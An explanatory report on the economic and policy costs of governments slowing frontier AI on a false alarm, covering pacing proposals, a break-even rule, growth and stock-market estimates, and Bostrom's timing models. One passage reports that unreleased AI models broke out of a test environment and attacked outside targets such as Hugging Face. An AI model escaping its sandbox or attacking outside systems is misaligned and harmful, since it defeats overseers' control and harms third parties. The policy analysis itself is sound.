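# The Costs of Acting Too Early: Government Intervention in Frontier AI on a False Alarm

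## What it means to act too early, and which costs are claimed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lead that work. Many researchers, and lately the heads of some of these companies, think governments may have to slow it if the models become too dangerous to control. Escalation is a government's move from watching AI development to restricting it. A government can get this decision wrong by missing a warning, which means failing to act in time against a real danger, or by acting on a false alarm, when the danger is absent or much smaller than officials believed. False alarms also do harm, and the argument over when a government should step in depends in good part on how much.

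### The warning and the possible measures

The warning sign behind most recent proposals is AI that does AI research. If models take over designing and testing their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, and people could lose the ability to check what they are building. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reviewed the evidence in 2026 and found it mixed. The length of the software tasks that models can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, projects that AI will do over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. It was less clear whether automation had already sped up progress. Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Officials have to decide on evidence of this kind, because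 if they wait until nobody disputes the trend, the models they hoped to prevent may already exist.

The mildest intervention is to ask companies to police themselves. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Demanding information from companies goes further. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes that companies send structured reports on dangerous capabilities, signs of lost control and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to working groups with responses prepared in advance. Neither of the two US agencies he has in mind can compel such reports today. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to see non-public material such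 as training processes and compute allocation. None of these measures stops a company from building a model, so a false alarm would mainly waste staff time and create some risk of leaks.

Other measures apply to a single model. A government can ask a company to delay a release, or it can block the release outright. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that US officials improvised regulation twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and that their tools included export controls.

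A limit on research computing restricts internal company work that customers don't see. It applies to compute, meaning the specialised chips, data centres and power that companies use to train and run models. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof recommends a hard cap on the compute that a company may use for research and development, with a progressive tax below the cap. He considers data-centre moratoriums and six-month training pauses worse options.

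A national pause halts the development of stronger models for a set period, usually while existing models stay in use. An international pause does the same in several countries at once. As Semafor described it, *AI 2040: Plan A* would have the United States and China stop frontier research together for a couple of years. The plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo.

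### Pacing proposals and the September 2026 calls

Pacing means keeping frontier AI development below full speed without stopping it, though some writers count a short pause as the first stage of pacing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists four options for the US government.

- A temporary pause. Companies could, for instance, have to spend all their compute on serving customers, which leaves none for training. The project regards this as a stopgap, and an imperfect one: companies could stockpile training data for later, and engineers could go on making existing models cheaper to run.
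- Minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of that safety research. A regulator then need not judge which experiments count as safety, because a company that did other research on this compute would be handing the results to its competitors.
- A lag on the models that companies use for research. They could use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The rule slows development most where AI speeds up research most. If AI contributes little to research, it costs little, and the project expects some sceptics to accept it for that reason.
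- A risk ceiling. Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk that each company's operations create, and the government would set a maximum, 1 percent a month in the example.

The ceiling caps a hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of such rules, notes that a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a probability of about 11 percent over a year. He also writes that an inspector checking the research lag would have to observe which model the company's researchers use. Checking the ceiling would require observing the hazard itself, and for that the inspector depends on assessors' judgement.

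In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown now. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a group of unreleased OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face.

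He first proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, then setting common limits on the pace of progress for companies in democratic countries, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk soon agreed, and within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

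In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself, but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### How an action can be premature

A government may act against a danger that never existed. The Institute for Progress acknowledges that fully automating AI research might only keep capabilities growing at their present rate, or that data shortages might hold them back. In either case, government restrictions on research would have been aimed at a runaway acceleration that was not going to happen.

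Intervention can also be too early when the danger is real but far off. The AI Futures Project would start aggressive pacing at about the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median dates for that point run from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether aggressive pacing today would be clearly good or close to neutral. They note that a fixed cut in research compute gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. Extra months are worth more later, when the risk is higher and the models can help with safety work. Early pacing does, however, set a precedent and give officials practice.

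A measure can also come too early to reduce a danger, even a real one. Amodei thinks that the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying them for such behavior would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn much more from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gan makes the more general point that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection, and nobody has measured how well it does. Delay can even add some risk, because a flawed model already in use has longer to do harm.

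These errors leave a government in different positions. If the danger was distant, officials can lift the measure and bring it back later. If they picked a useless measure, they have accepted its drawbacks and still face the danger.

### Why a false alarm looks like a success

If a government restricts AI development and no catastrophe follows, officials cannot tell from that outcome alone whether the danger was imaginary or the restriction worked.

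Restricting development removes much of the evidence that could show the restriction was unnecessary. If a warning has a 20 percent chance of being true, and a restriction would prevent the catastrophe nine times in ten, then a period without a catastrophe lowers the chance that the warning was true only to about 18 percent (0.18 / [0.18 + 0.80]). Without the restriction, if a real danger had a 75 percent chance of striking in that period, the same outcome would lower the figure to about 6 percent.

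Smaller incidents narrow the disagreement somewhat. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that models can behave in ways their developers did not intend. But Amodei concedes that it is easy to dismiss, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. His concern rests on a forecast of what a more capable group of agents would have done. Tests of stronger models during a slowdown could also narrow the disagreement, if the rules still let someone build and study those models.

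### The break-even rule

If officials cannot be sure, they need to know how likely a warning must be before acting on it makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true. Let *B* be what timely action saves on a true warning, net of the cost of acting, and let *C* be what the same action costs on a false one. Doing nothing counts as zero. The average gain from acting is

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*

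and this is positive when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

With *C* = 1 and *B* = 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent. A government that accepts those figures should act on a warning that is 90 percent likely to be wrong. The threshold rises quickly with *C*:

| Cost of a false alarm (*C*), with *B* = 19 | Probability needed to justify acting |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 percent |
| 1 | 5 percent |
| 5 | 21 percent |
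| 19 | 50 percent |

The danger is the same in every row. Two analysts can agree on *B* and on a 10 percent chance that a warning is true, and still give opposite advice because one puts *C* at 1 and the other at 5. This is why people dispute the size of *C* as well as the odds of catastrophe.

The rule assumes that the measure works. If acting costs 1 in either case and a fully effective measure would avert a loss of 20, *B* is 19, as above. If the measure works only half the time, *B* drops to 9 and the threshold doubles to 10 percent. The rule also treats the decision as a single choice between acting now and never acting, but officials can start with a mild measure and escalate as they learn more. The Institute for Progress recommends near-term steps that cost little, or bring other benefits, even if the risks of automated research prove low. These steps have a *C* close to zero, so even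 a very doubtful warning can justify them. For stricter measures, the institute recommends that the government set thresholds in advance and shift resources out of the riskiest research only once a company crosses one.

### The four claimed costs

Four claims about *C* recur. A restriction may mean losing economic and scientific benefits, such as faster growth and new cures. It may weaken the country's position against rival states; ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted that the White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China. It may cause regulatory flight, in which developers move staff, computing or product launches out of the country, or withhold products from it. And it may use up political capital, the support, trust and legislative attention the government would need to act on a later, better-founded warning.

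Supporters of pacing argue that some of these effects would go in the opposite direction. The AI Futures Project argues that early pacing makes later pacing easier, and that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese companies, because the Chinese companies copy from American models.

How long a loss lasts matters as much as its size in any one year. A loss is recoverable if the country later catches up, so that it loses only what it missed during the delay. It is permanent if output stays on a lower path after the restriction ends, or if the country never regains its lead. Suppose a pause sets development back by a year. If development then runs faster than it otherwise would until it reaches its old path, the loss stops growing. If it resumes at the old speed, the country indefinitely remains a year behind where it would have been.

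Gan's model includes one way to make up time lost to a pause. In his scenario, compute doubles every six months even during the pause, so after a year researchers return to four times as much of it. If they use the same share of it for research as before, his equations imply that development that would have taken 18 months takes about 11, so a twelve-month pause delays the final milestone by only about five months. This depends on investors continuing to pay for chips throughout the pause. Rapid catch-up limits the damage from a false alarm, but it is dangerous if the warning was true. The AI Futures Project fears that compute left unused under an international agreement could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

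A recoverable delay can still do harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure came a few years later. Medicine as a whole can make up a delay of that length, but too late for the patients who die during it.

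## Putting a price on lost growth, discoveries and market value

Economic arguments against pausing AI usually start from the value of growth. In April 2026 the economist Matt Clancy estimated in *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars* that raising growth in US output per person from the usual 2 percent to 2.1 percent for a single year would be worth about $1.2 trillion. Clancy, who works for the Abundance and Growth Fund of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, was writing about progress in general, not about AI.

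### How a tenth of a point becomes a trillion dollars

US output per person is around $90,000 a year, so an extra 0.1 percent is worth $90 per person, or $30.6 billion across 340 million Americans. The gain recurs every year because growth returns to 2 percent from a slightly higher base, which keeps output 0.1 percent above the path it would otherwise have followed. Clancy assumes the average American is 40 and retires at 65, so the gain lasts 25 years and totals $765 billion.

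Clancy then adds the value of longer life. US life expectancy has risen by about 0.1 years per year for several decades, except during covid. If technological progress drives that rise, 5 percent more progress adds 0.005 years per person, or 1.8 days. He prices those days using the value of a statistical life year, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, or what extra wages they demand to accept more risk. The US health department's estimates run from $282,000 to $1.5 million. The lowest estimate gives $1,410 per person, or $479 billion in total. The highest would make the health gain alone worth about $2.6 trillion.

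This sum counts a dollar in 2050 as equal to a dollar now, which makes the total too high. At a discount rate of 3 percent, 25 yearly payments of $30.6 billion are worth about $530 billion today. The sum also leaves out people born later and treats 0.1 percent of the economy as a fixed amount even though the economy grows, which makes the total too low. Clancy built a fuller model that addresses these problems. Coefficient Giving's *What Is Progress Worth?* (2026), a public calculator based on that model, projects two paths over 300 years, with and without the extra progress, and calculates how much cash, paid today, would make people equally well off without that progress. On Clancy's default settings, the answer is again $1.2 trillion.

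A tenth of a point is 5 percent of a normal year's progress, or about 18 days of it. By the same arithmetic, Americans would lose about $24 trillion if American progress in every field stopped for a year and nobody ever made it up.

### Krier's argument and a reply from Ord

Séb Krier, who writes on AI policy, used Clancy's calculation to argue against an AI pause. In a comment that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted, he wrote that talk of pausing made him think of the cumulative value the world would lose, the people who would stay in absolute poverty, and the needless deaths from delayed medical advances. He allowed that some version of a pause may be worth considering in some circumstances, but he wants strong evidence for it. In terms of the break-even rule, he thinks *C*, the cost of acting on a false alarm, is very large.

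Clancy's figure alone doesn't establish that, because he priced a change in all technological progress, while a pause delays one technology. To estimate the cost of a pause from his trillion, an analyst also has to know how much AI adds to growth, how much of that depends on new frontier models, and whether developers later make up the lost time. Krier's comment is a few sentences long and doesn't address these questions. Clancy does assume an answer to the last one. In his calculation, growth returns to normal after the unusual year but the difference remains, which implies that progress lost in a slow year is never made up.

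The philosopher Toby Ord analyzed shifts of this kind in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). His analysis also applies to pauses, though he was not writing about them. He imagines all kinds of progress, from science to social norms, happening a year earlier, which shifts the whole curve of quality of life over time a year to the left. A one-year delay shifts the curve to the right, so every discovery still arrives, but a year late.

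What the shift is worth depends on how the curve ends. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord measures the value of humanity's future as the area under the curve. Let *q*(*t*) be the quality of life in year *t*, and let *T* be humanity's last year. If progress stands still for one year and *T* does not move, people get an additional year at today's level and miss one at the final level. The change in total value is

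*q*(0) − *q*(*T*)

which is a loss if life is better at the end than now. But suppose a technology that humanity invents brings about the end. Then the delay postpones the end as well, and the change is simply +*q*(0), one more year of life as it is today. Ord says explicitly that he is not arguing that progress is bad. His complaint is that historians and economists who praise it rarely ask which of these cases applies.

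A false alarm is mostly the first case, because the AI danger was absent or small and the delay did not postpone an AI catastrophe. The delay might still postpone some other disaster that AI would have helped to cause. Models that also include the cost of a catastrophe apply to true warnings. On a false alarm, the delay lowers living standards in each year until they stop rising, and for anyone who discounts the future, most of the cost falls in the next few decades.

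The reply to Krier that "it only delays the gains" is therefore weaker than it sounds. An economy that grows at 2 percent a year and is 0.1 percent poorer than it would have been is about 18 days behind, and as long as it stays 18 days behind, it stays 0.1 percent poorer. Clancy and Ord describe the same event in different units. To show that the loss is temporary, a supporter of pausing has to argue that AI would later catch up to where it would have been without the pause.

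Ord's paper gives some reason to think it might. He notes that if only some fields moved ahead, the others would probably hold them back. Conversely, if AI alone fell behind, chips, energy supply and business practices should keep improving, and AI developers could use those improvements when they resumed.

### A worked example

Suppose AI adds half a percentage point a year to US growth, and a one-year delay removes that half point for one year. In a $30 trillion economy, output is then $150 billion a year lower than it would have been, or about $440 per American. The total loss depends almost entirely on what happens to output after the delay.

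| After the one-year delay | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Output stays $150 billion a year lower, counted over Clancy's 25 years | $3.75 trillion |
| The same, with Clancy's health gains added in proportion | about $6.1 trillion |
| The gap closes evenly over five years | $375 billion |

In the last row, the shortfall shrinks steadily from $150 billion a year to zero over five years, so the total is $375 billion. If the loss is permanent, the total is ten times as large, not counting health effects. Partial catch-up would give a total between the two. In Gan's rebound scenario, the delay shrinks from twelve months to about five. If lost output shrank in the same proportion, the permanent loss would be about $62 billion a year instead of $150 billion.

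None of these totals is discounted. Discounting reduces the permanent loss much more than the temporary one, because most of the permanent loss lies more than a decade ahead. At a 3 percent discount rate, the $3.75 trillion falls to about $2.6 trillion.

### How much does AI add to growth?

Half a point is close to what a broad group of forecasters expects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey, covered academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected annual growth of 2.5 percent, while government agencies and private forecasters typically project 2.0 percent over the medium run. The difference isn't a pure measure of AI's expected effect, since the respondents may have been more optimistic for other reasons too.

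Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects far less. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimates that total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, will rise by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in June that he more recently put the rise at about 0.55 percent, with 5 percent of tasks profitably automated in the near term and GDP rising by 1 to 1.5 percent. The newer productivity and task figures imply an average saving of about 11 percent on the automated tasks.

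The same arithmetic can produce a much larger result. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic used data on how people use its Claude models to estimate 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, compared with Acemoglu's 0.06. Anthropic sells Claude, but the two estimates also differ over what AI does for people who use it.

Neither method allows for AI that can do most work better than people, though the growth survey did ask about such a "rapid" scenario. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that the median economist forecast growth of 3.3 percent for 2030 and 3.5 percent for 2050 in that scenario, while the median AI expert forecast 3.7 and 5.3 percent. In some growth models, growth can be ten times its usual rate, because AI that fully substitutes for human labour can multiply the workforce as fast as companies can build computers.

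| Estimate | AI's addition to growth, points a year | Yearly output lost after a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, productivity | 0.055 | $17 billion |
| Acemoglu, GDP | 0.1 to 0.15 | $30 to 45 billion |
| Growth survey, median | 0.5 | $150 billion |
| Anthropic, productivity | 0.7 to 1.8 | $210 to 540 billion |
| Rapid scenario in 2030, economists | 1.3 | $390 billion |
| Rapid scenario in 2030, AI experts | 1.7 | $510 billion |
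| Explosive growth of 20 percent | 18 | $5.4 trillion |

The right-hand column shows each rate applied to a $30 trillion economy, assuming as before that the delay removes AI's whole contribution for a year. The highest figure is more than 300 times the lowest. No other input to the cost of a false alarm varies this much. Better data on today's economy won't settle which rate is right, because most of the disagreement in the survey was over what highly capable AI would do to the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14 percent.

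Losing the rapid scenario for good would be much worse than reaching it late. With growth of 3.5 percent a year, the US economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050, compared with $43.7 trillion at 2.5 percent. Output in 2050 would be about $0.5 trillion lower if the faster growth began one year later, and $11 trillion lower if it never began. Opponents of a pause who cite the full value of advanced AI are therefore estimating the cost of a permanent ban rather than a delay.

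Economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that US productivity grew roughly 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent a year over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He inferred this from the fact that the economy kept growing while adding only 181,000 jobs. The estimate covers a single year and does not separate AI's effect from everything else that affects output per worker.

Clancy's dollar values also depend on the gains being shared broadly, since he gives every American the same $90. In the survey's rapid scenario, the share of adults in the labour force falls from 62 percent now to 55 percent by 2050, and AI accounts for about half of the decline, roughly 10 million jobs. A delay would postpone those job losses along with the growth, but the dollar totals above don't include the effect of postponing the job losses.

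### What a frontier pause leaves running

The worked example also overstates the loss because existing models would stay in use. *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* (Guthmann, September 2026) lists what could continue. Companies could still fine-tune models, which means training them a little further for a particular purpose, and improve harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and lets it work through long tasks. They could also connect models to more services, reorganise their own work around them, and run data centres more efficiently. Guthmann asked how much growth the world would lose per year if only this were allowed, and said he had not seen great analysis of it.

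Adoption takes time, which lowers the cost of a short pause. Brynjolfsson describes the US economy as moving from investment in AI to a "harvest phase". In that phase, a large part of next year's gains comes from models that companies already have and are still learning to use. Anthropic's estimate is also based on the use of existing models, so a frontier pause would leave much of it intact. Companies that can't train new models would also have spare chips, and might use some of them to serve customers.

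In the worked example, the loss falls from $150 billion a year to about $38 billion if new training runs account for a quarter of AI's near-term value, or to $120 billion if they account for 80 percent. Nobody has measured this share, and it grows with the length of the pause, as companies run out of ways to get more from an old model.

People disagree about how much economic growth existing AI models could support during a pause. Some supporters of a slowdown expect growth above 5 percent a year even if basic AI intelligence stopped rising in 2027, because engineers would keep adapting the technology to robotics and other uses. Sceptics doubt that general-purpose robots would arrive during a real pause, since the robots may need the advances that the pause would stop.

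### Deaths and discoveries in the interval

Catching up later does not help patients who die during the delay, so medical losses should be counted separately. Clancy's method of adding health to income tends to obscure this.

His assumptions do give a rough scale. A year of ordinary progress adds 0.1 years to the life expectancy of each of 340 million Americans, which is 34 million life-years. Suppose a one-year pause delays frontier models that would have supplied a tenth of a year's medical progress, and nobody ever makes up the difference. Americans then lose 3.4 million life-years, worth about $960 billion at the lowest official value. The tenth is assumed only to show the arithmetic.

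After full catch-up, most of the 3.4 million life-years are recovered, and the remaining loss falls on people who were already ill. A 30-year-old who will need a heart drug at 70 is unaffected if researchers find it in 2031 instead of 2030, but someone dying in 2030 misses all the benefit it could have given. If a disease kills 50,000 people a year and the cure comes a year late, up to 50,000 people die who could have lived, even if research later catches up.

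Delaying AI by a year need not delay treatments by a year, though. New drugs must go through years of human trials, and if trial capacity is the bottleneck, finding more candidate drugs sooner mostly means that more of them wait to be tested. Laboratories would also keep using existing models during a frontier pause. But a much more capable model might design better trials or find treatments that today's models never would, and the pause would delay those benefits by its full length.

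Krier gives no number of deaths. The largest claims come from people who expect advanced AI to cure ageing or greatly extend healthy life. About 60 million people die worldwide each year, so on that view a one-year delay could lead to tens of millions of deaths. That number depends almost entirely on a forecast of what future AI will do, so a government that does not share the forecast has little reason to accept it.

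The same distinction applies to science in general. If a theorem is proved in 2028 instead of 2027, researchers lose only the use they would have made of it in the meantime. Krier's point about poverty is closer to the medical case, because a family that leaves poverty a year later can't get that year back. Clancy's $1.2 trillion also leaves out this loss, since it counts only benefits to Americans.

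### A simulated stock market crash

Share prices seem to offer a quicker estimate of the cost, since investors already value future AI profits. In May 2026 an individual investor published a simulation of how a pause would affect share prices, partly to decide what to do with his own AI shares. His median estimate was that the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, would immediately fall 27.8 percent, or $20 trillion, and still be down 17.6 percent, or $12.7 trillion, a year later.

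He assumed that an international agency drastically limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Progress in AI capabilities slows to a fifth of its previous speed, and spending on training falls by 90 percent. Interest rates reach about 7 percent in 2029, compared with 11 percent if AI development continues without regulation. Prices partly recover because panic and forced selling caused part of the first drop.

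Frontier AI companies lose 69 percent of their value, chipmakers 56 percent, and hyperscalers (the large technology companies that own most of the data centres) 34 percent. Companies outside AI lose 12 percent but are almost back to their old value within a year.

| Assumption varied | Smallest immediate fall in the S&P 500 | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | 22.5 percent | 31.8 percent |
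| How much of AI's value needs new training runs | 22.2 percent | 31.2 percent |
| How fast computing supply could grow | 24.1 percent | 30.8 percent |
| How strict regulation is after the pause | 24.5 percent | 30.3 percent |
| Length of the pause, from one to four years | 27.5 percent | 29.6 percent |
| How many easily automated tasks remain | 27.1 percent | 28.4 percent |

A four-year pause is hardly worse than a one-year pause because most of the simulated loss comes from the permanent slowdown that follows. In the median case, AI progress resumes at only half its unregulated speed, and even under the mildest rules simulated it reaches just 75 percent. In the first year of the pause, revenue in the fast-growing part of the AI industry is $0.6 trillion lower than it would otherwise have been. In 2040, ten years after the pause has ended, it is $175 trillion lower. If a government recognised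 a false alarm and removed its restrictions completely, the loss should be smaller, but none of the tables covers that case.

The growth assumptions are also extreme. Without a pause, GDP growth climbs to 30 percent a year by 2040, and AI revenue reaches $200 trillion that year, more than the world economy produces today. The investor calls some of his assumptions fairly arbitrary, and he assumes that share prices before the pause contain no bubble. His program also calculates an implied loss of $840 trillion in the value of AI companies, more than eleven times its $72 trillion valuation of the whole market before the pause. The simulation is much more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than as a forecast.

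### What markets did in September 2026

The calls for a slowdown that began on Saturday, 12 September 2026 provided a small real-world test of how investors would react. The following Monday, the S&P 500 fell 0.5 percent, though more of its stocks rose than fell, Choe (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell 3.4 percent. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7 percent in Tokyo, but Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until the next year, which was bad news for SoftBank regardless of any slowdown.

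Some companies gained. Intuit and Adobe, software firms whose shares had suffered from fears of AI competition, rose by more than 5 percent. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reported that the technology sector fell 1.67 percent while communication services rose 2.79 percent. Chipmakers were falling that morning, but Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were all up, according to Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that these companies could respond to a slowdown by using the data centres they had and building no more, so their spending would fall while revenue kept rising.

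That is the opposite of the simulated 34 percent fall for hyperscalers, but the two events are hardly comparable, because nobody had imposed a pause in September. Luria himself doubted that the companies were slowing down, because none had announced a halt to training, and President Trump played down the need for government checks. If a pause would cut the index by 27.8 percent, and the slowdown calls caused the whole 0.5 percent fall, then investors had raised their probability of a pause by less than 2 percentage points. But the calls may not have caused the whole fall, because oil prices jumped on the same day, the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5 percent, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week.

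Any damage the calls did to the wider market was short-lived. On 6 October the S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.93, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). That was 2.6 percent above its close on the Monday after Amodei's essay. The larger fall came later and had other causes. By 16 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq was 11 percent below its October record, after the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had unsettled investors, according to Reuters' *Wall Street slumps on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results, Anthropic IPO* (2026). A week later Nvidia reinstated him and shares rallied, but the market was still $5 trillion below its peak, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*. That loss, which occurred without a pause, is a quarter of the immediate loss simulated for a two-year pause.

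### Lost share value and lost welfare

The November fall also shows why an analyst can't measure welfare by share prices alone. Investors lost trillions on paper while AI companies kept serving the same customers with the same models and data centres. A share price is an estimate of future profits, adjusted for interest rates and risk, and it can fall because the estimate was too high. If AI shares are overpriced before a pause, part of any crash is a correction that would have happened anyway.

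Profits are also only part of an economy's output. Some of the profit investors expect from AI would come from wages companies no longer pay, or from customers who leave other firms. When Intuit and Adobe rose in September, their shareholders gained part of what Nvidia's shareholders lost. A crash can still do harm if, for instance, pension savings shrink, households spend less and companies cancel sound investments. Those effects belong in *C*, but they are smaller than the fall in market value. Adding that full fall to Clancy's lost output would count the same future income twice.

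In other respects, share prices understate the loss. A company that sells a cure for $10,000 earns only $10,000, even if the patient would have paid everything they owned. Cheap or free AI services may be worth far more to their users than the revenue they bring in. Most of the benefits that Krier worries about losing, such as longer lives and less poverty, would go to people who own no AI shares.

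## Models that weigh delay against catastrophe

None of these totals shows how much danger would justify the losses. A few researchers have built models that measure the losses from delay and the danger of catastrophe in the same units. They built them for real dangers, but the same equations also give the losses from waiting when the danger is small, distant or imaginary.

### Bostrom's surgery calculation

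In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when humanity should launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), considering only the interests of people alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence that works as intended to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

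His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

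so people gain on average as long as *x* is below about 97 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. Discounting also lowers the limit, because years in the distant future then count for little. At 3 percent a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, his formula cuts the limit from 97 to about 44 percent. All these limits apply to a permanent ban, since the alternative to launching is to go without superintelligence forever.

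A second model covers delay. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed share each year, but people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. Let *p*₀ be the risk of launching today, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which safety research reduces the risk. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

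and if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. Without discounting, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1 percent a year | Risk falls 10 percent a year | Risk falls 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | none | none | none |
| 5 percent | none | none | 7 months |
| 20 percent | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
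| 50 percent | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Almost any delay is a mistake if the danger is small. Delay is also a mistake if the danger is large but safety research achieves little, because people die while they wait and the launch is hardly safer afterwards. Long waits make sense only if the danger is large and research reduces it at a moderate pace. Discounting at 3 percent lengthens the wait in this model from the 8 months in the table to 2.6 years.

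The same equations give the loss from a false alarm. If a government delays a safe launch by a year, the average person's expected remaining life falls by 2.4 percent, from 1,400 years to about 1,366. When the risk is low, a one-year delay therefore has to cut the probability of extinction by about 2.4 percentage points to be worthwhile.

That requirement is too strict for a short delay because the model spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today are young enough to survive a few years of waiting. A death rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths a year worldwide, but the actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. At the actual rate, a one-year delay has to cut the risk by only about 0.7 percentage points.

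### Why he would pause late and briefly

The timing formula assumes safety research always proceeds at the same rate, but Bostrom expects it to speed up sharply once developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then test that system and use it to help with the research. Until then, researchers have to work with weaker models and don't know how the final system will be built. Once they have the system, he imagines very fast progress for some weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns.

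On these assumptions, the best plan is usually to reach the capability quickly and then hold back full deployment for a few months or years. In many of his scenarios, it is worth speeding up the earlier work to reach the period when safety research is most productive sooner. An early pause leads to deaths during the delay and improves safety less per month than a later one would. A long pause keeps causing deaths after most of the useful safety research is finished.

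In another version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is. The risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely at the start. Developers run a new test each time safety research has cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with a 30 percent risk fails the test 30 percent of the time. The best policy is to launch soon if the results are good and otherwise keep working. If the system was fairly safe from the start, the launch typically comes within a year or two. Testing can thus shorten a false alarm, though these tests can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

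A real pause might continue after the evidence justifies ending it. Bostrom worries that officials could postpone the launch each time the date arrived. He is least worried about a leading company that uses its lead to take precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer than it should, and a tightly enforced international ban leaves no country where development could continue. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

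### The objections to counting only people now alive

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets the author answer any attack on the reckless conclusion by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström also objects that the model counts people's well-being but leaves out most of their preferences. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and the paper he criticizes does not discuss consent.

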